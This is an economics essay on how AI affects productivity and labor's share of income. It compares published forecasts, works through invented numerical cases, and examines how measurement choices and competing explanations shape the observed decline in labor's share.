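In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider GDP growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

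Newer experiments have produced larger savings than the early ones. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks and randomly assigned them one of 13 AI models or none. Those with AI earned 81 percent more base pay per minute. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8 percent. Extending this trend, Merali projected an average productivity gain of 175 percent by the middle of the coming decade and calculated that AI would raise US productivity by about 20 percent over ten years.

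That result is too high because the formula requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. A worker who is 175 percent more productive needs 36 percent of the original time, a saving of 64 percent. With a 64 percent saving, the calculation gives about 7 percent, or about 11 percent with logarithms. The 7 percent figure is still roughly ten times Acemoglu's, but Merali assumes that firms use AI for every task it could affect and that running it costs almost nothing.

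Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses Claude, the company's own model, to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 real conversations would take with and without its help. The average saving was about 80 percent. The paper calculates that if the whole economy adopted such models over ten years, labor productivity would grow by an additional 1.8 percentage points a year and TFP by about 1.1 points. These figures do not include the time people spend checking the work afterward, and the projection assumes that the models do not improve. Earlier randomized trials mostly found savings of 14 to 56 percent, and some found a loss of time.

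In January 2026 Anthropic cut its estimate of how much AI raises labor productivity, after taking failed tasks into account. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, requests that software sent to Claude succeeded about 60 percent of the time for tasks under an hour and about 45 percent for tasks over five hours. The bank BMO puts the revised gain at 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points a year.

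Estimates based on time savings are also reliable only if AI remains cheap to run, because saving time does not necessarily reduce costs, as case B shows.

Other forecasts fall between these. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add about 0.1 points a year to TFP growth, according to BMO. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD working paper, gives 0.25 to 0.6 points. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) estimate up to 0.9 points, based on 65 American industries. Their model also allows for a Baumol effect, in which industries with slow productivity growth hold back the total as their share of spending grows.

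Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year is below nearly all later ones and is best understood as a calculation for the AI of 2023. The later estimates are also calculations rather than measurements. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) objects that researchers have rarely made direct estimates of the crucial inputs, such as how quickly gains shrink from one task or firm to the next. It also cites Danish records showing that chatbots had only small effects on workers' earnings and hours.

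### So-so technologies

Acemoglu studied automation that saves little money well before he wrote about AI. His work with Pascual Restrepo, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes, separates two effects of automation. It displaces workers from their tasks, which lowers demand for labor. It also raises productivity, which makes goods cheaper or people richer and so raises demand for labor in other tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines "so-so technologies" if they are just good enough to replace workers but hardly cheaper. These machines displace as many people as much better ones would, but they raise productivity only a little and so create few jobs elsewhere.

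Case B is a so-so technology. It displaces as many clerks as case A but saves only a twelfth as much, and the firm still has a reason to buy it. So resource saving cannot be measured by the number of firms using AI or the number of jobs it replaces. Acemoglu told Fortune that even widespread automation brings little benefit if it is only slightly cheaper than people or if the cost of integrating it cancels the gain.

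TFP can overstate the gain from even a so-so technology, because the calculation uses the freed clerks' old pay of 6. If they can produce only 4 each elsewhere, the economy gains less than the measured saving. That is why NDP in case B stayed below its original level even after all the displaced clerks found work.

### Errors in measuring capital

TFP is a remainder, so it also includes every error in output, labor and capital. Capital is the hardest of the three to measure. An owner who uses a machine pays no visible rent for it, so economists have to calculate its annual cost:

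user cost = (financing rate + physical depreciation rate − growth rate of the machine's price) × price of the machine,

with an adjustment for taxes and subsidies. Suppose an AI company buys chips for 1,000, pays 5 percent for financing and loses 20 percent of the chips a year to wear. If the price of such chips falls by 10 percent a year, using them costs 350. If it falls by 30 percent, using them costs 550.

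A mistake of this kind can make case B look like case A. The AI equipment in case B depreciates by 210 a year. If statisticians assumed that it lasted twice as long and recorded only 105, the economy's costs would appear to fall by 115, to 785. This apparent saving would be almost as large as the true saving in case A.

Some AI may also be missing from the inputs. BEA notes that firms may get AI as part of software they pay for, and that higher TFP in industries that use a lot of AI may reflect inputs not measured directly. Economy-wide capital figures also have to include the AI company's equipment. Uncounted intangible capital, such as trained models, causes further errors.

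### Busy and idle capacity

Measured TFP also changes when firms use their workers and equipment more or less intensively. Suppose the firm in the example had expected higher sales and kept 100 clerks when it needed only 90. Laying off the extra ten saves 60, or 6 percent of GDP, with no new technology.

A recession, by contrast, lowers measured TFP. If weak spending in case A reduced output by 10 percent while the staff and equipment stayed in place, the measured TFP gain would be about 3 percent instead of 13. A real saving could therefore almost disappear from the figures in a slump like the one Citrini Research described.

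The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a TFP series that tries to remove these swings, and the adjustment can matter a great deal. According to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adjusted TFP grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent.

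CSIS also suggests looking at output. In the technology boom of 1995 to 2000, output growth rose from the usual 3 percent a year to about 5 percent. After the recessions of 2001 and 2009, productivity rose because firms cut labor faster than output. This comparison helps but cannot settle whether fewer resources are producing the same output, because case A also has fewer workers and no output growth, yet its saving is real.

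### Pure profit in capital's share

The official account divides the whole value of production between labor and capital, so pure profit is counted in capital's share. In the clerks' economy this gives capital a weight of 40 percent, although depreciation and the normal return amount to only 30 percent of GDP. When capital replaces labor, the extra weight exaggerates the growth of inputs.

With weights of 60 and 40 percent, TFP rises by about 7 percent in case A instead of 13. It falls by 8 percent in case B, although the economy has saved a little. Statisticians usually average the shares from before and after a change, which would give about +6 and −6 percent. In case C, TFP still doesn't change, so the pay cut would look better than the AI service in case B.

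Fernald and Neiman give a correction for a single industry:

true TFP growth = measured TFP growth + (markup − 1) × labor's share × (capital growth − labor growth).

The markup is the ratio of price to cost, here 1,000 ÷ 900, or 1.11. The correction adds nearly 7 points in case A and 9 points in case B, which brings the results back to 13 and 1 percent.

The price formula goes wrong in a different way if the return on capital comes from market interest rates, which leave out pure profit. It would show no gain in case A, where profit absorbs the whole saving. In case C it would show TFP falling by 28 percent, because it would include the lower wages but not the matching profit.

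Removing pure profit from capital's share does not always improve estimates of TFP. Fernald and Neiman found that for Singapore, using economy-wide cost shares gave a worse estimate than the usual method. Favored firms had different profits and capital costs from other firms, and using a single set of national shares made shifts between the two groups look like better technology. Measuring TFP properly in such an economy requires separate figures for each group of firms.

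## Choosing a measure of labor's share

The United States has several measures of labor's share, unlike the clerks' economy, where a single share fell from 60 percent before AI to 32 percent afterward. In 2026 two of the U.S. measures hit record lows, 52.8 and 49.6 percent, while Fortune (2026) reported that employees receive 61.9 percent of GDP. Lincicome (2026) notes in *Capitalists of the World Aren't Uniting Against Workers* that no standard measure exists. Calculating the share requires deciding which producers to include, whether to subtract depreciation, and whose income counts as pay.

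### Which producers to include

The broadest measure divides all compensation of employees by gross domestic income (GDI). It covers every producer, but that includes the self-employed, whose income the accounts do not split between labor and capital, and government, which earns no profit.

Researchers who want to avoid splitting mixed income often look only at corporations, which have none. This measure covers less of the economy. Nonfinancial corporations produced about 51 percent of American GDP in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A corporate measure also changes when corporations become partnerships or partnerships become corporations, even if everyone's income stays the same.

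The best-known labor share series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) covers the nonfarm business sector, which produced about 76 percent of GDP in 2025. The sector includes corporations and the self-employed but excludes farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and households.

If AI replaces workers mainly in business, a measure of labor's share that covers only business will fall more than one that covers the whole economy. In another invented economy, business produces 760 of a total income of 1,000. If business payrolls fall by 76 and owners gain the same amount, labor's share drops by 10 points in business but by only 7.6 points in the whole economy.

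### Before or after depreciation

Both American record lows are shares of gross totals. As with the tax firm, labor's share of the net total is higher. Subtracting depreciation can also change the size of a fall, as the clerks' economy shows:

| | Before | Case A: AI, large saving | Case B: AI, small saving | Case C: pay cut, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share of GDP | 60% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
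| Labor share of NDP | 67% | 41% | 46% | 36% |

Workers receive 320 in all three cases. Their share of net output falls least in case B only because depreciation is highest there, which leaves less net output to divide.

A net share better measures how workers and owners divide the income they could spend without depleting the country's capital. A gross share measures how much of the value of production goes to workers' pay, and it does not depend on estimates of how fast chips and software lose value.

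The choice of denominator probably explains Fortune's figure of 61.9 percent, which comes from the accounting firm KPMG. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) gives employees' share of GDI as 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025. GDI and GDP are nearly equal, so 61.9 percent is far too high for a share of GDP. It would fit a share of national income, which excludes depreciation.

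The Heritage Foundation's *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948* argues that the entire decline in the official series comes from using gross income and from how the BLS treats the self-employed. In its figures, labor earned about two-thirds of the net income of nonfarm businesses for most of the postwar period. It predates the declines of the 2020s, so it cannot explain the latest record lows.

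### Housing and government

The accounts treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves, and count the rent they would have paid as output, hardly any of which is pay. Government and nonprofit institutions mostly have no sales, so the accounts value their output largely by its cost, most of which is pay.

Suppose employees in the invented economy earn 500 of the 1,000. Government and nonprofits produce 160, of which 140 is pay, and owner-occupied housing adds 80 with no pay.

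| Coverage | Employees' pay | Total income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 500 | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Without housing | 500 | 920 | 54.3% |
| Without government and nonprofits | 360 | 840 | 42.9% |
| Business only | 360 | 760 | 47.4% |

Excluding housing raises labor's share, while excluding government lowers it. The case for excluding both is that neither has an employer who divides income between staff and profit. But government staff are workers too, and housing is a large part of what people consume, so there is also a case for including them.

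Housing can also change the trend. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, points out that wages and salaries rose by 68 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while rental income, including what homeowners notionally pay themselves, rose by 92 percent. It attributes the gap to a housing shortage, not weak wage growth. This is a fair objection to the GDI measure, but the BLS series, which excludes owner-occupied housing, also fell to a record low, so housing cannot account for the whole decline.

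### Splitting the income of the self-employed

Self-employed people in the invented economy have mixed income of 100. If none of it counts as labor income, labor's share is 500 out of 1,000, or 50 percent. If all of it counts, the share is 60 percent. A proportional split divides mixed income between labor and capital in the same ratio as the other 900. Employees receive 500 of that 900, so labor's share is 55.6 percent.

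Counting none of self-employment income as labor income is simple and needs no assumptions, but it treats a freelance translator's whole income as a return on capital. Counting all of it ignores the return on a farmer's land or a dentist's equipment. A proportional split avoids both extremes, but it applies the same ratio to the translator and the dentist, who use different amounts of capital.

BLS instead assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. If their hours would be worth 120 at that rate, labor's share is 62 percent. Their actual income is 100, so the method implies that their capital earned −20.

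Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) found that in the American data, the official BLS method implied a negative return on the capital of the self-employed during the 1980s. It therefore overstated labor's share in those years and made the later decline look steeper. They compared it with two older methods, one of which divides self-employment income in the same way as the rest of nonfarm business income, and concluded that the BLS method accounted for about a third of the official decline. According to MR Online, the official series was well above both alternatives until the late 1990s, when the three generally converged. The correction therefore matters much more for comparisons with the 1980s than for those that begin in 2000.

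The split also matters when firms turn employees into contractors. Suppose employees with average pay, who earn 50 in total, become contractors and do the same work for the same money. Compensation falls to 450 and mixed income rises to 150.

| Treatment of mixed income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Count none as labor | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Split in proportion | 55.6% | 52.9% |
| Count all as labor | 60.0% | 60.0% |
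| Use employees' hourly pay | 62.0% | 62.0% |

The simplest measure falls by 5 points even though nobody has lost any income. A reader who saw only compensation and GDI could mistake this for AI replacing workers.

The BLS method avoids this error but can make the opposite one. If the new contractors' income then drops from 50 to 40 and their customers keep the difference as profit, labor's true share falls. Counting all mixed income as labor gives 59 percent, but the BLS method still gives 62 percent because the contractors work the same hours and employees' pay has not changed. If AI pushed down freelancers' fees before it affected wages, the official series might not show the fall in labor's share.

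Cette, Koehl and Philippon, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The labor share is not in general falling* (2019), corrected for self-employment, housing income and the choice of start and end dates. They found no general decline in labor's share across advanced economies. The American share still fell after 2000, which they called a puzzle.

### Owners who work for their own companies

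Looking only at corporations does not completely avoid the problem, because many people own the company they run and can take their income as either wages or profit. American tax law gives them reasons to prefer one or the other. An ordinary corporation, or C corporation, pays tax on its profit, and its shareholders pay tax again on dividends. An S corporation pays no corporate tax, and its owners report the profit on their personal returns.

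In 2017 a high-income owner who took another $100 from a C corporation paid about $50 in tax if it was profit and $43 if it was wages. For an S corporation, the tax on $100 of profit was about $40, so its owners paid less by taking profit instead of wages. They must pay themselves a "reasonable wage", but as Platypus Economics notes, that standard is loose.

Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022) used tax records in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* to measure how much pay owners had relabeled as profit. They followed 183,000 firms that switched from C to S corporations between 2000 and 2012. In the year of the switch, labor payments fell by 2.29 percent of sales, and profits rose by a corresponding amount. New technology is unlikely to have reached each firm in the same year it changed its tax status, so the shift must have been mostly relabeling.

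Smaller firms relabeled more pay as profit, and firms with sales above $100 million relabeled none. After adjusting for firm size, Smith and colleagues treated 1.22 percent of all S corporation sales as relabeled pay. Adding it back raised labor's share of corporate value added by 0.89 percentage points in 2017.

The corporate labor share also fell because many law firms, consultancies and investment funds, which spend much of their income on people, chose to be partnerships instead of corporations. The remaining corporations had lower labor shares on average. Including the partnerships added another 0.79 points to the labor share.

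Labor's official share of corporate value added fell from 62.9 percent in 1978 to 57.9 percent in 2017, and the two corrections removed about a third of that decline. All of the remaining decline came after the early 2000s.

The same income is missing from the figures for 2026. S corporation owners' relabeled pay counts as profit in both series. The GDI measure counts none of a law partner's income as pay, while BLS counts only what an average employee would earn in the same hours. Both shares are therefore probably too low, but the trend is wrong only if missing pay changes as a share of total income. Relabeling would need to have grown quickly in 2025 and 2026 to explain the latest falls, and the tax data Smith and colleagues used end in 2017, so they can't show whether it did. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein accepts the correction of about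 a third and still considers the decline real.

### Pay in shares

Companies also pay employees in shares and stock options. If the shares rise in value, tax rules can treat part of the employee's gain as capital income, as Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) explains. It quotes *Human Capitalists*, a study of American manufacturing, which found that such pay amounted to 7 percent of the industry's value added in 2019. Adding it to wages reduced the measured decline in labor's share since the 1980s by 32 percent. For highly skilled employees, whose share had fallen from 17 to 11 percent of value added, the adjustment nearly eliminated the decline.

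In case A, the AI company pays its two engineers 20. If it also gave them shares worth 10 that the accounts did not record as pay, counting those shares would raise compensation from 320 to 330, reduce the owners' surplus to 670, and make labor's share 33 percent.

How much stock pay to count as labor income is debatable. An engineer who receives shares worth 10 and sells them years later for 30 has earned 10 by working and 20 as a capital gain. Outside shareholders made the same gain without working, and national income excludes capital gains, so counting the whole 30 as pay would overstate labor's share.

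### The record lows of 2026

The two record lows describe different quarters and use different definitions:

| | 52.8 percent | 49.6 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Producers | Nonfarm business | Whole economy |
| Income counted as labor's | Employees' compensation plus estimated pay of the self-employed | Employees' compensation only |
| Total | Nonfarm business output | GDI |
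| Earliest year in the series | 1947 | 1929 |

The main differences partly cancel. BLS adds pay for the self-employed, which raises its figure. It also excludes government, which lowers the figure, and housing, which raises it. The 3.2-point gap between the figures therefore does not mean that labor's share fell by that much in one quarter. News reports sometimes mix up the definitions; Popular Information (2026), for example, described the 52.8 percent as a share of GDP.

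International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of the economy's income. This is true only of employees' pay; counting a reasonable part of self-employment income as pay would put the share above half. The employee share also understates how far labor's share has fallen since 1929, because far more Americans then worked for themselves, many of them on farms, and so it left out more of labor's income than it does now.

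The second-quarter drop in the BLS series happened mostly because prices rose much faster than pay; productivity growth contributed little. Bernstein estimates the growth of labor's share as roughly the growth of hourly pay minus inflation minus productivity growth. In the business sector, which differs from the BLS headline sector only by including farms, hourly pay grew at an annual rate of 2.4 percent, the price of output at 7.4 percent and productivity at 1.2 percent. The share therefore fell at an annual rate of about 6 percent, or 1.5 percent in the quarter.

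Revisions to labor's share can be as large as a typical quarterly change. BLS first published 52.9 percent for the second quarter in August, then lowered it to 52.8 percent in September after small revisions to pay and prices. It revised the first-quarter figure more, from 54.1 to 53.7 percent. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, had reported the original 54.1 percent as a record low, even though Fortune (2026) had earlier reported a record low of 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025. The 54.1 percent could be a record only because BLS had since revised the 2025 figure upward.

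The 52.8 percent figure for the second quarter of 2026 may be out of date, given the latest BLS data, from 5 November. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, shows labor's share in the third quarter 1.6 percent (not percentage points) lower than a year earlier. For the second quarter it shows a fall of 1.8 percent, but the figures published earlier, 54.6 percent for 2025 and 52.8 percent for 2026, imply a fall of 3.3 percent, so BLS must have revised at least one of them. If BLS revised only the 2026 figure, it is now about 53.6 percent, and if it revised only the 2025 figure, that is now about 53.8 percent. BEA usually revises several years of its accounts each September, which probably explains the change.

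The 49.6 percent figure is newer but provisional, because it relies on BEA's first estimate of third-quarter GDI, published on 25 November. Axios reported 51.4 percent for the third quarter of 2025, which suggests a fall of 1.8 points (3.5 percent) in a year, about twice the fall in the BLS series. Different definitions may explain some of that difference, and revisions may explain some too, since Axios published its figure before BEA's 2026 update. A fair comparison would take both years from the same release. Reclassifying some business spending as investment can also lower labor's share without reducing anyone's pay.

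## Working out why labor's share has fallen

By almost any measure, labor's share of American income is well below where it was in the 1970s and 1980s, but economists disagree about the cause. In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2022) found more than 12,000 works from one decade that mention both "labor share" and "decline".

The cause matters as much as the size of the fall. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, used a model to compare two falls of equal size. If labor's share falls because machines have become cheaper, the average household gains a great deal. If it falls because firms have raised their markups, the average household loses a little. The main explanations should also leave different traces in the data:

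| Explanation | Expected trace |
|---|---|
| Cheaper capital goods | Largest falls where capital prices dropped most; faster growth in capital per worker |
| Automation of tasks | Falls within the industries that automate; pay grows more slowly than productivity |
| Offshoring | Largest falls where imports grew most |
| Growth of highly profitable firms | Sales shift to firms with low labor shares; the typical firm's share holds steady |
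| Higher markups | Pure profit rises, while labor and capital costs both shrink as shares of output |

### Cheaper capital goods

Karabarbounis and Neiman collected corporate accounts from 59 countries for 1975 to 2012. Labor's share of corporate value added fell by about 5 points worldwide, and it trended downward in 42 of the countries. Capital goods became about 25 percent cheaper relative to consumer goods, and labor's share tended to fall more in countries where capital prices fell more. Karabarbounis and Neiman used this pattern to estimate that cheaper capital explains about half of the global decline.

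How much of the fall in labor's share cheaper capital can explain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms switch from labor to capital when capital becomes cheaper. "The Global Decline of the Labor Share" estimates this elasticity at 1.25. At that value, if capital's cost falls by 10 percent relative to wages, firms use about 12.5 percent more capital per worker, so capital's share of costs rises despite the lower price. With an elasticity of 0.8, they would use only 8 percent more, and capital's share would fall. At exactly 1, capital's share would stay the same because the larger quantity would offset the lower price.

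In the clerks' economy before AI, labor accounts for two-thirds of costs. Suppose the yearly cost of using a unit of capital falls by a quarter relative to the price of goods, while firms keep the same markup and everyone stays employed. Once wages and the amount of capital have adjusted, the results are:

| Elasticity of substitution | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of costs (66.7% before) | 68.5% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
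| Change in the wage | +15% | +15% | +16% |
| Change in output per worker | +12% | +15% | +21% |

Wages rise in all three columns, but in the last one labor's share falls because output per worker rises more than wages. Cheaper AI capital of this kind would therefore lower labor's share only if the elasticity were above 1.

The main weakness of this explanation is that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are below 1. Glover and Short (2019) put it near or below 1 and concluded that growth in capital per worker cannot explain the global decline. *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share* raises a second problem with its finding that the price of capital as a whole has stayed roughly constant relative to output, despite better technology.

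The timing doesn't fit well either. Capital goods also became cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, when labor's share was stable. After 2000 the American share fell faster, but Elsby and colleagues found that growth in capital per hour of work slowed. They also found that the American industries with the largest drops in equipment prices from 1987 to 2011 did not have the largest falls in employees' share.

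### Tasks that move from people to machines

Cheaper equipment can leave the clerks' tasks as they were, whereas the AI service in cases A and B takes over some of those tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, include both kinds of change in one formula:

labor share = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − Γ) ÷ Γ) × (capital cost ÷ wage)^(1 − σ)].

Here Γ is roughly the share of tasks that people do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The capital cost and the wage are both adjusted for productivity. Cheaper equipment changes only the cost ratio, so its effect depends on σ. Automation lowers Γ, which reduces labor's share whatever the value of σ. New tasks for people raise Γ and labor's share with it.

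As American farms mechanized, labor's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870. In industry, where there were new jobs for machinists, factory hands and clerks, labor's share rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used the accounts of 61 American industries from 1987 to 2017 to calculate how much of the change in each industry's labor share came from wages and capital costs, assuming an elasticity of 0.8. They attributed the rest to changes in tasks. By this measure, automation reduced the demand for labor by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35 percent, for a net reduction of about 10 percent over the thirty years. Between 1947 and 1987 the two effects had almost canceled out, at 0.48 and 0.47 percent a year.

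The method attributes to automation whatever its other factors don't explain, so it can mistake other changes for automation. It assumes competitive markets, in which firms cannot raise markups or push pay below what workers add to output. In case C, where no machine replaces anyone, it would attribute more than three-quarters of the 28-point fall to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo partly answer this objection by showing that their estimates are related to separate measures of automation and new tasks in each industry.

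Recent models of AI reach different conclusions about pay depending on how easily AI replaces people. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026), better AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI is far above standard estimates. This is only modestly reassuring, because evidence from older machines may not apply to AI that can do a clerk's whole job.

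Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, find that additional AI capacity lowers total labor income if AI is a close substitute for people and raises it if not. Near full automation, total labor income can shrink while average pay in the remaining jobs rises. Wage figures that cover only people with jobs could therefore rise while workers as a group lose income.

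### Imports and bargaining power

Offshoring can lower labor's share without any new technology, because the work that moves abroad is often the most labor-intensive. Elsby and colleagues calculated how much more each American industry would have to produce if the country made everything it imports. Employees' share fell most in the industries where this figure grew most. If imports caused this whole relationship, they would account for 3.3 percentage points of the 3.9-point fall in employees' share of nonfarm business income.

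Elsby and colleagues say their result is not causal. For instance, industries that import more may also automate more. Grossman and Oberfield describe another study, which found that labor's share did not fall more in manufacturing industries that faced more Chinese competition.

Labor's share also fell in China, India and Mexico, which Karabarbounis and Neiman count as evidence against a simple trade explanation. But Elsby and colleagues suggest that a factory using a lot of labor by American standards may use little by Chinese standards, so moving it there could lower labor's share in both countries.

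The explanation closest to case C is that workers have lost bargaining power. Union contracts covered 14.6 percent of American private-sector workers outside farming in 1987 and 7.7 percent in 2011. Considered alone, this decline in coverage could account for 1.5 percentage points of the fall in employees' share, but the estimate is imprecise and falls to almost zero once imports are included. Comparisons between industries may miss part of the effect because some firms without unions match union pay.

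### Large firms and markups

Labor's share can also fall without any change at the typical firm. Suppose one firm pays 70 percent of its value added to workers and another pays 40 percent. If each produces half of an industry's value added, labor's share is 55 percent. If the second firm's part of the industry's value added grows to three-quarters, labor's share falls to 47.5 percent, although neither firm has changed how it divides its income.

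Autor, Dorn and colleagues, in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, tested this idea with firm-level data from the US Economic Census since 1982. As they predicted, labor's share fell most in the industries where a few firms gained the most market share, and the decline came largely from sales moving between firms. They suggest that technology or globalization pushed sales toward the most productive firms, which they call "superstar firms".

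*The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* (Kehrig and Vincent, 2020) disputes the superstar account for manufacturing. Labor's share there fell from 61 percent in 1967 to 41 percent in 2012, while at the typical plant it rose by more than 3 percentage points. Production did move to plants with low labor shares, as the superstar account predicts, but those plants' shares had fallen as they grew rather than being low from the start. The reason was higher revenue per worker than at other plants, not lower wages. These plants also charged higher prices, which suggests that strong demand for their products played a part.

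Higher markups are another possible reason. If firms choose how much labor to hire so as to maximize profit, then

labor's share of sales = percentage rise in output from 1 percent more labor ÷ markup,

where the markup is the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger applied the same relationship to company accounts, using the cost of goods sold, which combines materials with some labor. They estimated that the average American markup rose from 21 percent above cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016, mostly because of firms whose markups were already high. If nothing else had changed, that rise would have cut labor's share by a quarter, much more than it actually fell.

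The estimate also depends on which costs it includes. According to Grossman and Oberfield, markups calculated from labor and from materials move in opposite directions over time. Adding marketing and management expenses makes the rise in markups much smaller. The method assumes that firms of different sizes use the same technology. If large firms automated more than small ones, their spending on labor would fall relative to sales, and the method could record this as a higher markup.

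### Why the estimates cannot be added

If the estimates are taken at face value, cheaper capital explains half of the global decline in labor's share, and imports explain 85 percent of the American decline. Glover and Short attribute 59 percent of the American decline to an aging workforce, because older employees change jobs less often and so have less power to demand higher pay. These three estimates add up to nearly twice the actual fall, although they use different measures and periods. Grossman and Oberfield calculate that the explanations in the whole literature add up to three or four times the fall.

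Several explanations for the fall in labor's share can describe the same event. Better computers may lead firms to replace workers, help large firms outgrow small ones and allow those large firms to charge more. One researcher would then attribute the effect to technology, another to superstar firms and a third to markups. Grossman and Oberfield suspect that researchers looking for causes of a decline neglect whatever pushed labor's share up.

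Many studies also compare industries or regions, which hides any change that affects all of them. Suppose automation lowers labor's share by 2 points more in banking than in restaurants. The same technology may raise wages throughout the economy, and if the elasticity is below 1, higher wages raise labor's share in both industries. The comparison still shows a 2-point difference, but the national fall may be smaller or zero.

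David Autor and Anna Salomons used industry data from 19 countries to attribute a fall of about 7 points in labor's share after 1970 to automation. But Grossman and Oberfield calculated that the data would look much the same if technology had no lasting effect on the overall share.

### Dividing capital income

The accounts can partly distinguish the explanations, because each implies a different kind of capital income. Cheaper capital, with an elasticity above 1, raises the share of output that firms spend on using capital. Higher markups raise pure profit instead. To separate the two, economists estimate the yearly cost of capital by applying the user-cost formula for a machine to the value of all capital, with the return investors require as the financing rate.

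The estimate of pure profit depends heavily on the return investors require, which the accounts do not show. Suppose the capital in the clerks' economy before AI is worth 4,000, depreciates by 2.5 percent a year and does not change in price. If investors require 5 percent, the normal return is 200, depreciation is 100 and pure profit is 100, as in the example. Pure profit rises to 140 if they require 4 percent and falls to zero if they require 7.5 percent.

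The economist Simcha Barkai estimated the required return on capital for American business from interest rates on corporate debt and returns on stocks. By his calculation, capital costs fell by 22 percent as a share of value added between 1984 and 2014, while the share going to pure profit rose by 13.5 percentage points. Labor's share fell too, and higher markups should reduce both shares. The fall in capital costs is hard to reconcile with the idea that workers lost income because firms were spending more on machines.

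Karabarbounis and Neiman later gave the remainder a more neutral name, "factorless income", because it is the income left after subtracting estimated payments to labor and capital. It could be pure profit, the return on capital missing from the accounts (such as some intangible capital), or the result of using the wrong cost of capital. They found none of these explanations fully satisfactory but thought errors in the cost of capital came closest.

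Their main evidence comes from the years before Barkai's period. Interest rates rose sharply around 1980 and then fell for decades. If the cost of capital is based on those rates, pure profit was even higher before the rise than in recent years, dropped suddenly when rates rose, and then recovered. But labor's share did not jump when profit dropped. As the economist Matthew Rognlie pointed out, the usual explanations for markups, such as fewer competitors, cannot account for such sharp reversals. Barkai's estimate is therefore weak evidence that pure profit has reached a new high, though profit may have risen since the 1980s.

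The choice of required return also affects how much of an AI company's income counts as pure profit. In case A, the AI company's normal return of 40 would be 5 percent on equipment worth 800. If investors considered AI risky and required 7.5 percent, the normal return would be 60, and the company's pure profit of 20 would disappear.

### Depreciation and short-lived chips

Rognlie found that subtracting depreciation makes the recent level of labor's share in American nonfinancial corporations less unusual. Labor's share of gross value added has fallen below its earlier range, while its share of net value added remains within its own earlier range because it rose between the 1940s and 1980 before declining. Both shares still fell by 6 to 7 percentage points from the 1980s to the 2010s.

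AI chips could widen the gap between labor's gross and net shares. For example, a building and a set of chips might each be worth 1,000, with a required return of 5 percent and steady prices. If the building loses 2 percent of its value a year, using it for a year costs 70, of which 20 is depreciation. If the chips lose 25 percent, using them costs 300, of which 250 is depreciation. Owners keep 50 after depreciation in both cases. An economy that moves from buildings to chips could therefore have a much lower gross labor share without its owners being any richer.

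In separate work on depreciation, Karabarbounis and Neiman showed that whether net or gross figures are the better guide to inequality depends on what caused labor's share to change. Net figures, like TFP, also depend on how long statisticians assume the chips last. If the AI equipment in case A loses 240 of its value a year instead of the recorded 120, labor's share of net output is 48 percent, not 41.

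### The split in cases A, B and C

Labor loses 28 points of GDP in all three cases, but the points go to different kinds of capital income:

| Change, in points of GDP | Case A: AI, large saving | Case B: AI, small saving | Case C: pay cut, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | +12 | +21 | 0 |
| Normal return | +4 | +6 | 0 |
| Pure profit | +12 | +1 | +28 |

In case B, nearly all the income labor loses goes to pay for equipment. In case C, all of it becomes pure profit. Case A combines the two, and its extra profit comes from a real saving in labor and capital.

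Higher pure profit alone does not distinguish case A from case C. If the firm in case C had cut pay from 6 to 4.8 instead of to 3.2, total pure profit would be 220, the same as in case A. Low profit also does not rule out case A, because competition could pass the whole saving on to customers.

Adding depreciation and the normal return helps, because a pure pay cut leaves both unchanged. But firms can automate and cut pay at the same time. Suppose the AI company has the same costs and charges the same price as in case A, but its service replaces 30 clerks instead of 50. Those clerks cost 180 and the service costs 180 to provide, so the economy saves nothing. The firm then uses the threat of more automation to cut the total pay of the other 70 clerks from 420 to 300.

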